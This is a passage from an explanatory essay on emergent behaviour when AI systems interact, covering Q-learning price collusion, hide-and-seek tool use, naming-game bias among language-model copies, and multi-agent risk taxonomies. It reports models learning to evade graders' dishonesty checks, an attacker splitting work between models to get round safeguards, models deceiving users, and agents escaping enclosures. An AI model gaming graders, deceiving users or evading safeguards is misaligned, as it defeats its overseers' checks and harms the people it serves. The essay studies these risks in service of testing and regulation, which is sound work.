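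Correcting the habit may be even harder, because a model penalized for dishonest answers may learn only that graders penalize dishonesty in that kind of test. The researchers hypothesize that this problem will grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. They suggest measuring the gap repeatedly during training. If the gap suddenly widens, the grader may be rewarding something the developers never intended, and they could correct the grader before continuing.

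## When trained AI systems interact with one another

The two meanings of "emergent behavior" overlap when the interacting systems can learn. An AI system may learn a skill by competing with others and keep it after they are gone, or it may have a quirk that nobody notices until many copies of the system interact. Experiments with pricing programs, game players and language models have produced examples of both.

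### Pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts

The Amazon booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested programs that had to find a strategy by trial and error. In each simulated market, two firms with the same costs set their prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. Each program chose among 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive price to above the monopoly price. It had a record of the previous round's prices but could not communicate with its rival, and nobody had instructed it to cooperate.

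The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from charging a given price after a given pair of prices in the previous round. With 225 possible pairs and 15 possible responses, the table had 3,375 entries. After every round, the program corrected one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

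α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how heavily it weights future profits. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9 and the old estimate is 10. If the program earns 2 and its best estimate for the next round is 12, the new estimate is 10.42. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and measured the result as:

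profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain in the main experiment was 0.85. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $150 under perfect collusion, a gain of 0.85 would mean earning $142.50. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other usually cut its price in response. When both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program cut its price to about 1.54. In most cases both prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. Programs with no record of past prices, which could not retaliate,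 stayed close to competitive prices.

Both kinds of emergence are present here. Each program learned to retaliate, though nobody had programmed it to, and a researcher can read this tendency from the program's table. But one program cannot keep a market's prices high by itself. The two strategies also fit together because the programs learned them against each other, and the strategies varied considerably from session to session.

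### New partners and different timing

Calvano's programs only ever interacted with the rival they had trained against. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which programs stopped colluding and priced competitively when paired with new opponents. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), pretrained Q-learning sellers still colluded after moderate changes to their learning rates. The findings are compatible because changing how fast a partner learns is a much smaller disturbance than replacing it with an unfamiliar one.

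The timing of price updates also matters. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tested simpler programs that did not take earlier prices into account. They reached high prices when they updated at the same time, but roughly competitive prices when they always updated at different times. Even after 100,000 rounds of updating together, programs lost their coordination once the researchers staggered the updates. Nobody could find this effect by examining one program alone, because it depends on when the programs update relative to each other.

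Programs like these cannot punish a price cut, so by Calvano's definition they are not colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly distinguishes "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs fail to find a profitable price cut. Customers overpay in both cases, but the remedies may differ. Staggered updates broke up coordination between the simpler programs, but it is less clear that they would stop programs that retaliate.

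Another objection, a practical one, is that the programs in the original experiment needed about 850,000 rounds to settle at middling settings. That would take more than a year and a half for firms that changed their prices every minute, and over 2,300 years for firms that changed them once a day, like the booksellers. The programs began raising prices much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learning can be faster without any built-in knowledge of economics. But according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

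The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of places with two competing stations, where profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase as 28 percent, citing an early version of that study. The difference between one adopter and two suggests an interaction effect, but the study was not a controlled experiment because the stations chose whether to adopt the software.

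### Language models as sellers

Firms may also let language models set their prices, and in a real market those sellers would differ from one another. The theory in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain, because an impatient seller has a stronger incentive to undercut its rival.

Suppose each seller earns $10 a round while prices stay high. A seller that undercuts the others earns $15 once, but their retaliation cuts its earnings to $6 in every later round. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, colluding is worth $100 and undercutting only $69, so the seller keeps its price high. If δ is 0.5, undercutting is worth slightly more, $21 against $20, and one such seller is enough to start a price war. Other differences between sellers may matter less. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the average profit gain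 still reached 0.71 when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses such outcomes as "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms set prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. This is a problem for regulators because, as Calvano and colleagues note, antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements.

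### Hide-and-seek

The surprising result in the pricing experiments lasted only while both programs were in the market, but competition can also teach an agent skills that it keeps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each team had one to three members. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

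The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so. Their strategies developed in six stages:

| Approximate number of games | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Both | Chasing and running away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps far from the shelter |
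| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and "surfing" it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies to emerge after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Surfing worked because the simulation let an agent standing on a box hold it and push itself along without touching the ground. The seekers had no reason to discover this until the hiders locked the ramps.

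The interaction was essential to the training because each team's success changed the problem the other had to solve, but it may not be essential afterward. A trained seeker could presumably use a ramp to enter a shelter that a person had built. Baker and colleagues partly tested whether the skills carried over by retraining the agents on other tasks, which involved abilities such as navigation and construction. On several of these, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or did better than untrained agents, but not drastically.

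Tool use is therefore emergence within a model, although interaction caused it. A developer can look for it by testing one agent after training, but it is hard to know what to look for, since the people who built this game did not foresee surfing.

### A bias that appears in a group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups of 24 copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The researchers gave each agent a record of its last five interactions but did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

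Every group settled on one name. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Although all the letters were equally useful, some won much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice.

The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two names, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose M 50.8 percent of the time, consistent with having no preference. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3 percent. The model was reacting differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had chosen M and met Q, then chosen Q and met M, went on to choose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this built up as agents with such histories met one another.

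Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single models. That is good advice, but a test of a single model can also reveal the bias if it supplies the right invented memory instead of an empty one. The researchers found the source of the bias by giving one agent at a time different histories.

Finding the right memory gets harder as the number of names grows. With two names and five remembered interactions, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible full histories, and a developer could test them all. With ten names, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion. Running the group is a practical way to find out which histories occur.

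Groups also differed in how many agents it took to change an established name. The researchers added agents that always used the alternative. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave up the less favored of two names even without any such agents. With the earlier Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one agent out of 48 (2 percent) was enough. The most resistant case took 67 percent. Someone who controlled a few agents might be able to redirect a large group, depending on the model and the convention.

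The experiment used meaningless letters, random pairings and copies of a single model, so it provides little evidence about how different companies' models would settle a dispute over something important.

### A classification for groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds, according to whether the agents share the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. *Conflict*, which would include a flash war, is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but who could all have done better by cooperating. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers keep prices high.

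They also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents misjudge or deceive one another because some know more than others |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections alters the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors undesirable habits |
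| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or carry out threats too rigidly |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new targets |

The classification excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish their use of "emergent" from that of Wei and colleagues, who apply it to abilities that appear as a model grows. Hammond and colleagues classify tool use in hide-and-seek under selection pressures because the individual agents have the skill.

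Some cases fit the categories awkwardly. Hammond and colleagues mention the Amazon price loop in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, although the two sellers were not cooperating and gained nothing. It fits much better under destabilizing dynamics, where they mention it again. They say that their risk factors overlap and may be incomplete.

Emergent agency has the least supporting evidence. When the report appeared in early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. There was better evidence that a person could combine models to get around their safeguards. In one experiment they describe, single models succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 43 percent when an attacker gave the difficult parts to Claude 3 Opus and the parts it would refuse to a weaker model without safeguards.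 The attacker divided the work, so the models did not need to react to each other.

### Three tests that a dangerous pair could pass

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives an earlier classification that starts with the single system. It describes three types of accidental failure. In a failure of *robustness*, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of *specification*, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of *assurance*, people cannot adequately monitor or control it.

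In "Phantom missile launches", one of their fictional scenarios, an American missile defense system called Global Eye mistakes glare from unusual weather over the Bering Strait for missiles and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese early-warning radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure, which is correct for the first step, since better image recognition would have prevented the false alarm. But the disaster also depends on how China's radar operators and commanders interpret an American launch. If a third country had really fired a missile and Global Eye had correctly tried to intercept it, Chinese radar could still have detected the interceptors, and the commanders could have made the same mistake. Making Global Eye more robust would not reduce that danger,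 but a hotline or an agreed way to announce interceptor launches might.

The brief does discuss interaction. It lists complexity, speed and competitive pressure as factors that make accidents more likely, and warns of "ripple effects" when many components depend on one another. But it treats these as conditions that worsen the three failures, not as a separate way for sound systems to fail.

In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 to drive, one with the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other with an Indian convention of moving left. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The result is hardly surprising, since the researchers chose conflicting conventions, but it is hard to say which model is defective because each learned a rule that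 works well where other drivers follow it.

The correct side of the road depends on what the other drivers do, so it is questionable to call this a robustness failure, even though neither model coped with a foreign driver. A model that always switched sides when it met a foreign driver would fail whenever that driver also switched.

With rivals the problem is worse. Suppose that two governments want their cyber defenses to answer an attack with slightly more force than they received. Each defense could pass all three tests:

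- It measures attacks accurately, even when an intruder sends it strange data, so it is robust.
- It responds as strongly as its government intended, so the specification is correct.
- Its operators can see what it is doing and switch it off, which provides assurance.

The two defenses would still escalate when they interact. The tests check each system against its own owner's wishes, but neither owner wanted the escalation. The off switch also works, though each side may be afraid to use it first.

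Hammond and colleagues make the same point under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", arguing that even capable agents that faithfully serve people with very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. The three tests still have some use. A misread sensor can start an exchange, so passing the robustness test removes one possible trigger.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates whether a risk involves one agent or several from whether it develops linearly or through feedback and cascades. The distinction is helpful because a failure between two agents can be very simple. The driving models failed because their rules were incompatible, with no feedback loop involved, so the right remedy would be a shared convention rather than a circuit breaker.

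### Testing alone, together and with one replaced

The following procedure can usually separate the two meanings of emergence:

1. Test each system alone. Include ordinary tasks, but also invented messages, prices or attacks of the kind that other systems might send.
2. Run the systems together on the same tasks and look for behavior that was absent before.
3. Replace one system with a different model or a simple fixed rule, keep everything else the same, and run the test again.

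If a model misbehaves on ordinary tasks when tested alone, the cause is within that model, as with the emergent misalignment of a model fine-tuned on insecure code. If the behavior appears only when two systems run together and disappears when one is replaced, it depends on that combination. The booksellers' programs would pass when tested alone and fail when tested together. Replacing the 27 percent markup with a small discount would send prices down instead of up.

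Sometimes the behavior persists no matter which system is swapped in. The remaining system may then react the same way to almost any other system, which its developer can investigate without knowing much about the others. The behavior may also persist because the systems share a design, which a tester can check by giving each one the same news separately and comparing their reactions.

For a learning system, it matters when the other agents are replaced. If the hiders were replaced after training, the seekers would still be able to use ramps. If they had been replaced during training with hiders that never built a shelter, the seekers probably would not have learned to use ramps. The first replacement tests whether an agent needs its opponent in order to show a skill it has already learned, and the second tests whether it needed that opponent in order to learn the skill.

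Results from language models vary from run to run, so each step needs many repetitions. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three among a hundred. Testers have to start with the most likely interactions and those that could do the most harm.

Rival armies can carry out steps two and three only with invented opponents. Two copies of an army's own system are a poor substitute for two rival systems, for the same reason that war games between copies of one language model were hard to interpret.

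### Who can fix what

The table compares the main cases:

| Case | What interacts | Where the surprise arises | Test that reveals it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | One model and its training data | Inside the model | Alone | The developer |
| Tool use in hide-and-seek | Agents in training | Inside each trained agent | Alone, after training | The developer |
| Bias in a naming game | Copies of one model | In the group, from how each copy reacts to its history | Together, or alone with invented histories | The developer |
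| The Amazon price loop | Two fixed pricing rules | Between the rules | Together | Either seller, with a price limit |
| Learned high prices | Rival firms' programs | Between the programs, although each has learned to retaliate | Together, then with one replaced | A regulator, or a firm that changes its own program |
| Flash war | Rival states' weapons | Between the weapons | Together, using invented rivals | Each state in part, both by agreement |

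Officials who mistake an interaction effect for a fault in one model tend to certify systems one at a time. A competition authority that tested each pricing program against a fixed price could approve two programs that later collude. A defense ministry might likewise respond to a clash between drones by retraining its own model to recognize targets better, when the problem was how strongly both sides responded.

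Officials can also make the opposite mistake and look for a second machine that had nothing to do with the problem. If a ministry's model deceives its users because of bad fine-tuning, neither keeping it away from other AI systems nor setting up a hotline to a rival government will help the users. Calling the deception an unforeseeable result of complex interactions would also give the developer an undeserved excuse, since testing the model alone could have revealed it.

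A skill that an agent learned by interacting with other agents can persist when it runs alone. For example, an agent that learned to break out of enclosures by competing with other agents may still be able to do so after it is isolated from them.

Officials can also make mistakes by treating all interactions between agents alike. When the agents belong to one developer, a government can require that developer to test them together before release and has no reason to wait for a treaty. When they belong to rival states, a successful trial with friendly copies may make both governments overconfident.
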